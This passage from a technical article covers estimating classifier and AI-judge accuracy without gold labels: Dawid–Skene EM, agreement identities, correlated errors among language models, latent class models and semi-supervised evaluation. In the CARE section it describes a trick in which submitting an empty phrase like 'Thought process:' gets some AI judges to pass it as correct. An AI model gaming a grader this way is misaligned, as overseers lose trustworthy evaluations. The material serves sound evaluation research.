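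Both become unstable when nearly all outputs belong to one class. At a harm rate of 0.1%, p(1 − p) is about 160 times smaller than in the running example, so the covariances used to estimate accuracy are almost zero.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The spectral methods were a response to an older approach. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed choosing the error rates and the share of right outputs that make the full set of verdicts most probable, again assuming conditional independence. No simple formula gives the answer, so they used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the error rates:

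1. Guess the true label of every output, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as gold labels, and calculate the share of right outputs and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. This is the maximisation step.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output is right, given the verdicts on it. This is the expectation step.
4. Return to step 2, counting an output with a 70% probability of being right as 0.7 of a right output and 0.3 of a wrong one. Stop when the rates no longer change.

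Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. Let R be the probability that the judges would give this pattern of verdicts to a right output, and W the probability that they would give it to a wrong one. Because of conditional independence, each is a product of the individual judges' rates. Then

P(right, given the verdicts) = pR / ( pR + (1 − p)W ).

Suppose the classifiers from the first example, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, judge a model that is right on 80% of its outputs. The majority vote passes 74.1% of the outputs, which is the algorithm's first estimate of the model's accuracy. The next pass raises the estimate to 75.3%, the one after raises it to 75.7%, and later passes move it slowly towards 80%.

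The algorithm also changes the labels of individual outputs. If the first judge passes an output and the other two fail it, majority vote labels it as wrong. With the correct rates, pR is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0432 and (1 − p)W is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0112, so the output has a 79% chance of being right. The chance is this high because the first judge is the best of the three and most outputs are right.

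Each pass raises the probability of the observed verdicts or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, depending on the first guess. Parisi and colleagues therefore suggested starting from a vote that weights each classifier by its entry in the leading eigenvector.

They tested this on 17 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields, with 33 standard machine-learning classifiers. Starting from the weighted vote gave a median accuracy at least as high as starting from majority vote. The choice mattered most when many classifiers were barely better than chance. This happened on several sets of stock-market data, where starting from majority vote sometimes produced poor results.

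Jaffe and colleagues ran a similar test in 2014 with ten classifiers on five datasets. In one dataset, the classifiers had to tell gamma rays from background noise in 19,000 telescope readings. A vote weighted by the classifiers' estimated sensitivities and specificities was about 2 points more accurate there than the vote Parisi and colleagues proposed, and both were clearly better than majority vote.

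These results are only indirect evidence about the accuracy estimates, because they measure the quality of the combined labels, and a weighted vote can work well even with rough weights. Parisi and colleagues tested the ranking of classifiers directly in a simulation with 100 independent classifiers and 600 items. The top-ranked classifier was the most accurate at least 80% of the time.

### Logical constraints between tasks

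An evaluator can sometimes detect errors without gold labels by knowing that certain answers cannot all be correct. If one classifier labels "Lincoln" as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimates accuracy from agreement among classifiers and logical constraints between categories. Its main data came from NELL, a Carnegie Mellon project that learned facts by reading the web, where classifiers decided whether a noun phrase belonged to categories such as bird, city or river. The constraints specify either that two categories exclude each other, like city and animal, or that one contains the other, as animal contains bird.

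The method turns the constraints into rules about errors. For example, if a phrase names an animal and a classifier labels it a city, the classifier has made an error. Other rules state that a classifier's output is the true label unless the classifier is in error, in which case it is the opposite. The method lets every label and error rate take any value between 0 and 1, attaches a penalty to each broken rule, and finds the values with the smallest total penalty.

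The constraints can also show whether the inferred positive and negative labels are swapped. If they were, most noun phrases would belong to several mutually exclusive categories at once. Where the constraints aren't enough to tell, the method adds a weak rule that classifiers are usually right.

Platanios and colleagues then compared the estimated error rates with the true ones, using six classifiers and 553,940 noun phrases. This is the most direct test of the historical methods. The reported errors in the estimates seem to be totals over the six classifiers, since the matching figures for ranking are too large to be averages. If so, the estimates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier with seven mutually exclusive categories, and by about 3 points with eleven categories and both kinds of constraint. Treating the majority vote as the truth gave errors of about 4 and 5 points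 in the same two settings.

In tests without constraints, Dawid and Skene's method was erratic. On 15 NELL categories with four classifiers, its error was 0.071, against 0.005 for majority vote and 0.004 for the new method. Majority vote was almost perfect on those data, so another method could do much worse but only slightly better. In the other test, 11 classifiers judged which of two story passages matched a scan of a person's brain activity. Dawid and Skene's method had an error of 0.044, better than majority vote's 0.057 but worse than the new method's 0.038.

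### Panels of AI judges

Panels of language models have revived interest in estimating accuracy from agreement, because a developer can have ten models grade every output for very little money. Several teams have compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority vote on data with gold labels.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine large models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four sets of 1,000 items. In three sets, the models judged the logical relation between short texts, and the gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they judged which of two answers was better. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 11 to 20 much smaller models on six datasets. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) used six models on three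 tasks. It weighted their votes using the EM algorithm and assuming conditional independence, which is essentially Dawid and Skene's method.

The table shows the percentage of combined labels that matched the gold labels:

| Study | Dataset or task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Kohli | SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Kohli | AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 |
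| Kohli | RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 55.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 54.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Relevance | 80 | 82 |
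| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Toxicity | 69 | 72 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Summaries | 60 | 61 |

Dawid and Skene's method did better than majority vote on seven of the thirteen, worse on five and the same on one. Averaged over all thirteen, it was about half a point behind, because it lost by 15 points on two of them. On those two, it chose correctly between two answers only 55% of the time, little better than chance.

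I don't think an evaluator could have predicted which datasets those would be. The algorithm finds the two groups of outputs that best explain the judges' agreement. If the judges all tend to rate long answers higher, for example, the groups may be long and short answers instead of right and wrong ones. Kohli likewise suggests that correlated verdicts caused the algorithm's errors on MNLI.

These figures are for individual labels, but an evaluator usually wants the overall share of correct outputs. Wrong labels can cancel out in that share, so a method with a poor result in the table may still have estimated accuracy well. However, a method that labels answers almost at random is hard to trust for either purpose.

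*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also used both methods as baselines for combining language models' answers on MMLU and on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. It reports better results from methods that also account for how well one model's answer predicts another's.

Dawid and Skene's method can also lose its advantage over a plain average when there are few outputs. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared the two on five judges' ratings, measuring each by its rank correlation with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the method scored 0.555 and the average 0.521. On random subsets of 50 summaries, the scores were 0.529 and 0.526. With 30 other randomly chosen panels of five judges, the method did worse than the plain average on all three of Ahn's datasets when there were only 50 items.

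On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method requires estimating 25 rates for each judge, one for every combination of true and given rating, and 50 items provide little or no data for most of them. Ahn's alternative places all the items on a single quality scale and describes each judge with five numbers. One measures how closely the judge's ratings follow quality, and the other four mark the boundaries between ratings. With 50 items, Ahn's method beat Dawid and Skene's in 83% to 100% of the random panels, depending on the dataset.

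A single good judge may be better than either way of combining judges. In Kohli's tests, the best judge, which Kohli identified using the gold labels, was right on 84.2% of the SNLI items, 6.5 points more than the majority vote of all nine. It also beat both methods on AlphaNLI and RewardBench.

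## What happens when classifiers make the same mistakes

The three-classifier identity estimates accuracy from how often the classifiers agree. It counts agreement on a wrong verdict the same as agreement on a right one, so classifiers that make the same mistakes look more accurate than they are.

### A pair with shared mistakes

The three classifiers from the previous section have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If the first two err independently, both are wrong on 2% of outputs (0.1 × 0.2) and they agree on 74%. If both are instead wrong on 5% of outputs, with their accuracies unchanged, they agree on 80%. The third classifier's errors are independent of theirs in both cases.

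The average product of the first two verdicts, M₁₂, rises from 0.48 to 0.60, while M₁₃ and M₂₃ stay at 0.32 and 0.24. The identity now gives

J₁ = √(0.60 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.894,

which means an accuracy of 94.7%. The other two estimates are wrong as well:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First classifier | 90% | 94.7% |
| Second classifier | 80% | 83.5% |
| Third classifier | 70% | 67.9% |

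The estimated J of each classifier in the pair is too high by a factor of √(0.60/0.48), or 1.12. The estimated J of the third, independent classifier is too low by the same factor, because it disagrees with two classifiers whose J is overestimated.

More unlabelled data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its error. The first classifier's true accuracy is 90%, but with 10,000 outputs the 95% interval would run from about 93.2% to 96.2%, and with a million from 94.6% to 94.9%.

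In the extreme case, the second classifier is a copy of the first. The two always agree, so the identity gives both an estimated accuracy of 100%. The third classifier's estimate is 66%, the rate at which that classifier agrees with the other two. An evaluator could accidentally create this problem by putting two lightly modified versions of one model on a panel.

### Why the verdicts may not reveal the fault

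Shared mistakes often have a common source, such as errors in the data both classifiers learned from. Suppose this source implies a verdict on every output, and this verdict is right 94.7% of the time. The first classifier matches it on 94.7% of outputs and the second on 83.5%, and each departs from it at random, independently of the other. The classifiers are then 90% and 80% accurate and agree on 80% of outputs, as in the example.

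The identity returned these same figures as accuracies, so it measured how well each classifier matches the shared source rather than the truth. The third classifier's 67.9% is its rate of agreement with the source.

The same thing happens to the estimate of the graded model's accuracy, which is usually what an evaluator wants. If the model is right on 80% of its outputs, the method that allows each classifier a separate sensitivity and specificity estimates the model's accuracy at 76.8%, which is the share of outputs that the shared source would pass.

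The data do not contradict this estimate. With three classifiers, the model has as many unknowns as the data have independent frequencies, so it fits the frequencies of all eight verdict patterns exactly. The same data therefore cannot be used to test the assumption of independence.

A fourth classifier does leave something over. If all four err independently, the products M₁₂ × M₃₄, M₁₃ × M₂₄ and M₁₄ × M₂₃ are all equal, because each is the product of the four J values. Add an independent fourth classifier with an accuracy of 70%, and the products are 0.096, 0.077 and 0.077. Something is wrong with the first product, but either of its factors could be too large. Two explanations remain:

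| | If the first and second share mistakes | If the third and fourth share mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the first classifier | 90% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of the second | 80% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the third | 70% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy of the fourth | 70% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy of the model being graded | 80% | 76.8% |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for each of the sixteen patterns. The classifiers' outputs reflect two hidden labels, one shared by the first pair and one by the second, and either could be the true label. Adding more classifiers that reflect one or the other would not show which is true. To determine that, the evaluator needs outside knowledge or some gold labels.

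### What medical statisticians found

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades because many diseases have no test accurate enough to serve as ground truth. They use Dawid and Skene's model but call it a latent class model, where the latent (unobserved) class is whether the patient has the disease.

Pepe and Janes worked out the formulas for three tests in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007). They concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails, and that any assumption about dependence must be justified partly by biology, meaning knowledge of how the disease produces each test result. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied models that allow for dependence. If the analyst chooses the wrong form of dependence, the estimates of sensitivity, specificity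 and prevalence can still be biased, and with few tests the usual comparisons of fit may not distinguish the forms. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review about tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

Analysts often fit the independence model first and then look for pairs of tests that agree more than it predicts. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) checks whether this works on simulated data from four tests, the first two of which share errors among ill patients. The simulations cover 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence and accuracy, with 1,000 datasets for each.

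The three checks identified the correct pair of dependent tests in only 10% to 12% of the datasets. In 50% to 65%, they wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent. In about a quarter to a third, depending on the check, they detected no dependence. The model overestimated the sensitivities of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points and by as much as 40, and it tended to underestimate how common the disease was.

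The four-classifier example suggests why the checks flag the wrong pair as dependent. A model that attributes the first pair's strong agreement to accuracy has to lower its accuracy estimates for the other two. It then predicts that the third and fourth classifiers will agree on 56.4% of outputs. They actually agree on 58%, so they appear to be the dependent pair. The checks worked better when the third and fourth tests were much more accurate than the dependent pair.

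Another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It used stored answers from two leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

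When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, two wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

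Models from the same company matched more often, and so did models with the same underlying architecture. Choosing judges from different companies would help very little on Helm, where sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the matching rate. The rate was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of that increase could come from errors in the answer key, since two good models will both give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, and both be marked wrong.

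The matching rate measures something slightly different from what the identity assumes. When two pass/fail judges are both wrong about an output, they have necessarily given the same verdict, so the relevant quantity is how often they are wrong about the same outputs. The matching rate is more relevant to judges that grade by comparing an answer with their own. Kim and colleagues simulated such judges by using the answers of the strongest model from each company as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated the more accurate ones.

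Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of overlap in one measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly across the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. The published version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so less confident answers count for less.

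The team then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models resemble an accurate judge. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored the smaller Qwen2.5 7B at 71% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67%. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

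Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They could not show what causes the similarity, they measured it only on multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. If the trend has continued, panels of current models are even less independent than the panels in these studies.

For pass/fail panels, the most direct figure is in the title of Kohli's paper: nine judges, two effective votes.

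### Asking one judge many times

An easier way to get several verdicts is to ask one judge repeatedly, since language models pick their words partly at random. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much repeated verdicts add. They had seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 verdicts in all.

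If two verdicts on the same output have a correlation of r once the true label is known, then k verdicts are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The formula can never exceed 1/r. Even for the judge that varied most, unlimited repetition would be worth only two independent verdicts.

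Zhang and Martinez first fitted a model that treats the ten verdicts on each output as independent. Most outputs passed nearly every time or failed nearly every time. Independent errors would produce that pattern only if the judge almost never erred, so the model estimated that the judge's error rates were near zero. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, it underestimated the sum of the two error rates, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which the judge passed wrong answers never contained the true value.

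The repair gives each output its own chance of passing. These chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. They vary around the judge's sensitivity for right outputs and around one minus its specificity for wrong ones. This adds only one unknown, r. Estimating it requires at least five verdicts per output in general, and the judge must pass right outputs more often than wrong ones. On the balanced questions, the new 95% intervals for the share of right answers contained the true value in 19 of 21 cases.

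The repair works less well when the verdicts are nearly identical, as they often were. In simulations with 250 outputs and r = 0.75, it still underestimated a total error rate of 25% by 10 percentage points, and using twenty verdicts instead of ten made no difference.

The method also fails when the judge is poor. In another simulation, 30% of 500 outputs were right, and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.55, so J was 0.20. Without labels, the method overstated the share of right outputs by 21 percentage points on average, even though the data met all its assumptions. With J this low, right and wrong outputs get such similar verdicts that the method can't separate the two groups using only 500 outputs.

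Gold labels for a random 50 of the 500 outputs removed the bias. The verdicts, however, then contributed almost nothing:

| Typical error (root mean square), in percentage points | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired model, no gold labels | 8.3 | 31.8 |
| Repaired model with 50 gold labels | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| The 50 gold labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Plain PPI with the same labels | 4.8 | 8.9 |

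The repaired model beats PPI here partly because the simulation satisfies the model's assumptions. PPI does not rely on such assumptions, and Zhang and Martinez recommend it, or a similar method, to anyone who has a random labelled sample and only wants an overall rate.

### Modelling the dependence between classifiers

An analyst using several different classifiers has to specify how they might depend on one another. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two approaches that medical researchers use most. One adds a term for each pair of tests that might share errors. The other adds a variable for an unseen trait of the patient, such as how advanced the disease is, that affects several tests.

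With few tests, it is impossible to add a dependence term for every pair. Four tests supply 15 independent frequencies, and the independence model uses nine, which leaves six. The four tests form six pairs, and the tests in each pair could depend on each other among the ill and among the healthy, which would take twelve more terms. The analyst therefore has to use knowledge of the tests to choose which pairs to model, or assume that the dependence has a simple structure.

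Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, assume that classifiers fall into groups. Each group follows a hidden "teacher", much like the shared source in the example, and the teachers err independently of one another. The method works in four steps:

1. For each pair of classifiers, compare products of covariances, as in the four-classifier example, using every possible choice of two other classifiers. Add up the discrepancies. A large total suggests that the pair shares a teacher.
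2. Sort the classifiers into groups using these totals.
3. Within each group, infer the teacher's verdict on every output. The classifiers in a group err independently around their teacher, so the ordinary method applies.
4. Treat the teachers as the classifiers and apply the ordinary method again.

The last step needs at least three teachers, because two classifiers are not enough to determine accuracy. We also can't tell from the verdicts that a teacher differs from the truth. As Jaffe and colleagues point out, a panel of independent classifiers is indistinguishable from a panel with a single teacher that is always right.

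In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method combined verdicts about as well as one given the true structure, as long as no more than six classifiers shared a teacher. With larger groups, it began to put classifiers in the wrong groups. The method was also tested on three datasets from a competition to detect cancer mutations, where laboratories had supplied over a hundred classifiers. Its average of the error rates on true and false mutations was 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for the method that assumes independence.

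We can infer little about estimates of accuracy from that gain, because the independence method's errors stayed the same to the first decimal when it was given the true accuracy of every classifier. Its problem on these data was how it combined the verdicts.

CARE, Zhao and colleagues' method for panels of AI judges, allows for influences that affect the whole panel, such as a shared bias toward long answers. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how strongly each pair of judges is linked after controlling for the other judges' scores. CARE splits this matrix into a part with few nonzero entries, which captures direct links between particular judges, and a part built from a few underlying factors, which captures the hidden influences. These include both the true quality of the answer and the judges' shared biases.

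CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest hidden influence and scores each answer by it. CARE-Tensor uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups that err independently once quality and the shared bias are both known. It then divides the answers into four types, good or bad and with or without the feature that triggers the bias, much as the earlier method divided outputs into right and wrong. To decide which types are good, Zhao and colleagues use either the strongest hidden influence, as in CARE-SVD, or a small set of answers that people have rated.

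The percentage of combined labels that matched the gold labels was as follows:

| Dataset | Average of the judges' scores | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.0 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

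CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six datasets, including the two PKU datasets on which Dawid and Skene's method did little better than chance. CARE-SVD did worse than the average on three and came close to chance on SHP, possibly because quality was not the strongest influence there. An evaluator without gold labels could not have known this.

CARE-Tensor also made a known trick less effective, in which an empty phrase is submitted and some judges accept it as a correct answer. The panel's majority vote passed the words "Thought process:" 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never passed them. For the single word "Solution", CARE-Tensor cut the rate only from 56% to 37%.

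The assumption that the strongest hidden influence is quality may be wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the two classifiers that share mistakes agree more strongly than any other pair on the panel, so a rule based on this assumption could easily select the source of their shared mistakes instead of the truth.

### How many gold labels the unlabelled data are worth

A few gold labels can show which of the possible hidden labels is the true one. According to a summary by NIH, the US medical research agency, Albert and Dodd followed their warning with a study in which some patients also had a definitive test. Even a small percentage of such patients made the estimates insensitive to how the tests' errors were assumed to be related.

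In the example, the agreement method estimates the graded model's accuracy at 76.8% instead of 80%, however many outputs the classifiers judge. About 160 gold labels, with no classifiers, give a standard error equal to that 3.2-point bias, so even ten million unlabelled outputs are worth at most about 160 labels. PPI++ with the first classifier as the judge would need only about 75 labels for the same precision, and it does not depend on the classifiers making independent errors.

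Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, turned this comparison into a general theory. They studied a method that estimates each classifier's accuracy from the three-classifier identity, using two other classifiers picked at random, and then combines the verdicts into labels. The alternative is to estimate the accuracies from gold labels. With m classifiers, of which d pairs share errors that the model ignores, the error in the combined labels due to misjudged accuracies is at most roughly

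m / (2 × gold labels)

when the accuracies come from gold labels, and

a × d/m + b × m / (unlabelled outputs)

when they come from agreement. Here a depends on how strongly the pairs are linked, and both a and b depend on how good the classifiers are. (The second formula leaves out some smaller terms.) Combining dependent verdicts as if they were independent adds a further error, which is the same in both cases.

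If no pair of classifiers shares errors, the first term in the second formula is zero, and one gold label can replace a fixed number of unlabelled outputs. That number was below five in the team's simulations with ten classifiers. If some pairs share errors, the first term stays the same however much data the evaluator adds, so the number of unlabelled outputs that one gold label can replace grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

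Chen and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to apply the identity with every possible pair of other classifiers, rather than one random pair, and take the median of the estimates. Suppose the first two classifiers on a panel of six share errors. Four of the first classifier's ten accuracy estimates then involve the second classifier and are too high, but the median falls among the other six. On a panel of five, three of the six estimates would be too high and the median would fall between the good and the bad ones, so the fix needs at least six classifiers. The proof also assumes that each classifier shares errors with at most one other, which would not hold for language models that all resemble one another.

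The team tried this on 50,000 film reviews, with simple rules that look for positive or negative words as the classifiers. They set 10,000 reviews aside for testing and measured the combined labels by their F1 score, which balances missed positives against false ones and is 100 for perfect labels. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the score was 64.8 without the median and 68.1 with it. Gold labels for all 40,000 gave 71.8, so the repair closed just under half of the gap. Smaller numbers of gold labels gave these scores:

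| Gold labels | Gold labels only | Combined with 40,000 unlabelled reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| 400 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

The 40,000 unlabelled reviews gave estimates about as accurate as 40 gold labels would without the median, and as accurate as between 80 and 120 would with it. The last column shows a weighted average of the two sets of estimated accuracies. The weight depends on how far apart the two sets are and how noisy the labelled estimates are. With 80 or more labels, the average did better than either source alone, but at 400 labels the unlabelled reviews improved the result by only 0.2 points.

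## Fitting a model to classifier scores with a handful of labels

Most classifiers produce a score, such as a probability, and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. Agreement methods mostly discard the score, but a mixture model can use it to estimate a single classifier's performance from an unlabelled pool and about ten gold labels. This requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

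### Two curves under one histogram

Suppose the judge in the running example gives each output a score instead of a pass or fail. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 2 for right outputs and on 0 for wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator can't see the two curves separately, because a histogram of the pool shows only their sum.

If the evaluator assumes that the histogram is the sum of two bell curves, then with enough data only one pair fits. Fitting means finding the centres, the widths and the share of outputs under each curve that make the observed scores most probable, usually with the EM algorithm. The fitted curves then answer most questions about performance:

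- The curve for right outputs covers 80% of the pool, which is the graded model's accuracy.
- A pass mark of 1 gives the judge a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%.
- The AUC, the chance that a random right output outscores a random wrong one, is 92%.
- An output that scores 0 has a 35% chance of being right. If the judge states probabilities, comparing them with chances like this one gives its calibration error, the average gap between the two.

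The histogram doesn't show which curve belongs to the correct outputs, but a few gold labels do. A single output labelled correct, with a score of 2, favours the right matching of curves to outputs over the reverse by about 30 to 1.

Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge that passed wrong outputs more often than right ones, with a J of −0.30. Without gold labels, their model usually ranked right outputs below wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.27. Gold labels for a tenth of the outputs raised the AUC to 0.72.

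When the assumption holds and the curves are far apart, the labels are needed for little more than identifying which curve belongs to which class. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) calculates how well any method can classify new cases from two bell-shaped clusters in many dimensions. When the clusters are well separated, a method without labels does roughly as well as one with some.

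Without an assumption about shape, however, the histogram gives no information about accuracy, because any split of each bar between right and wrong outputs gives the same total.

### One classifier and ten labels

Welinder and colleagues looked for standard distributions that fit the scores of each class. They took published classifiers with complete gold labels, fitted several families of distributions to 78 sets of scores, each from one class, and checked the fit on held-out scores. The gamma distribution, which has a long tail on one side, was among the best three for 53 sets, and the truncated normal, a bell curve cut off at zero, for 48. Every set had at least one of the two among its best three.

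Their method draws many plausible settings of the curves, given the scores and the few gold labels. For each setting, it fills in the missing labels at random, using the probabilities the curves imply, and computes the performance measure as if every case had a label. The spread of the results gives an interval for the measure.

The tests used pedestrian detectors, handwritten digits and satellite images, with 800 to 2,000 cases in each set. The error was the area between the estimated and true precision–recall curves, which show the share of flagged cases that are truly positive at each sensitivity. With 20 gold labels, the method nearly always had a smaller error than an estimate from those labels alone.

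When labels are incomplete, Welinder and colleagues suggest choosing the curves by trying several combinations and keeping the one that makes the data most probable. With so few labels, this mostly tests how well the sum of the curves fits the histogram, and a good fit doesn't guarantee that each curve matches a class.

The method did badly in later tests by Shanmugam and colleagues, who used truncated normal curves throughout. On five tasks with 20 gold labels each, its accuracy estimates were off by 13 points on average, compared with 6 for estimates from the labels alone. It also did worse than using the labels alone on every task with 50 or 100 labels.

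### Learning the meaning of a score from labels alone

Gronsbell and Cai (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance*, avoid assuming any curves. They use the labelled sample to estimate how likely a case with a given score is to be positive, by averaging the gold labels of cases with similar scores. They then give every case in the pool its estimated chance and compute the performance measures from those. For example,

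sensitivity = (sum of the chances of the cases above the threshold) / (sum of the chances of all cases).

This method uses the pool only to estimate how common each score is. The pool doesn't affect the estimated relationship between scores and gold labels, so a large pool can't override the labels. The method is therefore related to PPI, and for a simple average it approaches the ideal correction described earlier, which replaces each proxy label with the expected gold label. It needs a random labelled sample with enough labels to average over.

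Gronsbell and Cai applied it to models that find patients with a particular disease in hospital records. For rheumatoid arthritis, specialists had checked the records of 500 patients and left 43,514 unchecked. For multiple sclerosis, the numbers were 455 and 11,743. Using the labels alone gave estimates with 1.6 to 3.5 times as much variance. The arthritis model's estimated AUC was 94.9%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 from the labels alone.

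Here too, using the same labels to train and evaluate the models risked overstating their performance. In simulations with 200 labels and 20 predictors, the uncorrected method overstated sensitivity by about 16%. Splitting the labels reduced the bias to about 1% or less. The 95% intervals contained the true value between 90% and 99% of the time, even when the disease model had the wrong form.

### Several classifiers at once

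Shanmugam and colleagues' method, Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), returns to the mixture model but replaces the standard curves with flexible ones. It also uses the scores of several classifiers together, so each case is a point in a space with one dimension per classifier, or more if there are more than two classes. It works as follows:

1. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, and this spreads them over the whole number line. With more than two classes, a similar formula compares each class with the last one.
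2. Guess a label for each unlabelled case by drawing at random from the average of the classifiers' probabilities.
3. Estimate the distribution of scores in each class with a kernel density, which puts a small bell curve on every case and adds them up. As in Dawid and Skene's algorithm, an uncertain case counts partly towards each class.
4. Use these densities to recalculate the probability that each unlabelled case is positive. Gold labels stay fixed. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times.
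5. Draw labels for the unlabelled cases from the final probabilities, compute the performance measure, and average the result over 500 draws.

Kernel densities can take almost any shape, so the histogram alone can't determine them. If both classes use bell curves of the same width, steps 3 and 4 amount to replacing each unlabelled case's probability with a weighted average over all cases, giving the most weight to those with similar scores. The method therefore relies on cases with similar scores having similar labels, and on a reasonable first guess where no gold label is nearby.

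Shanmugam and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of a simpler procedure, which finds the dividing line from the pool and uses the labels only to decide which side belongs to which class. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the pool's size. The other part, which reflects the risk of assigning the classes to the wrong sides, shrinks exponentially with the number of labels.

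The theorem assumes that the two classes are equally common, that scores within each class follow a bell curve, and that the classifiers are independent within each class. But in four of the five two-class tasks in the experiments, only 3% to 11% of cases were positive. The average correlation between classifiers ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, and many classifiers differed only in the random seed used in training. SSME doesn't assume independence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its accuracy on such data.

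### How close the estimates came

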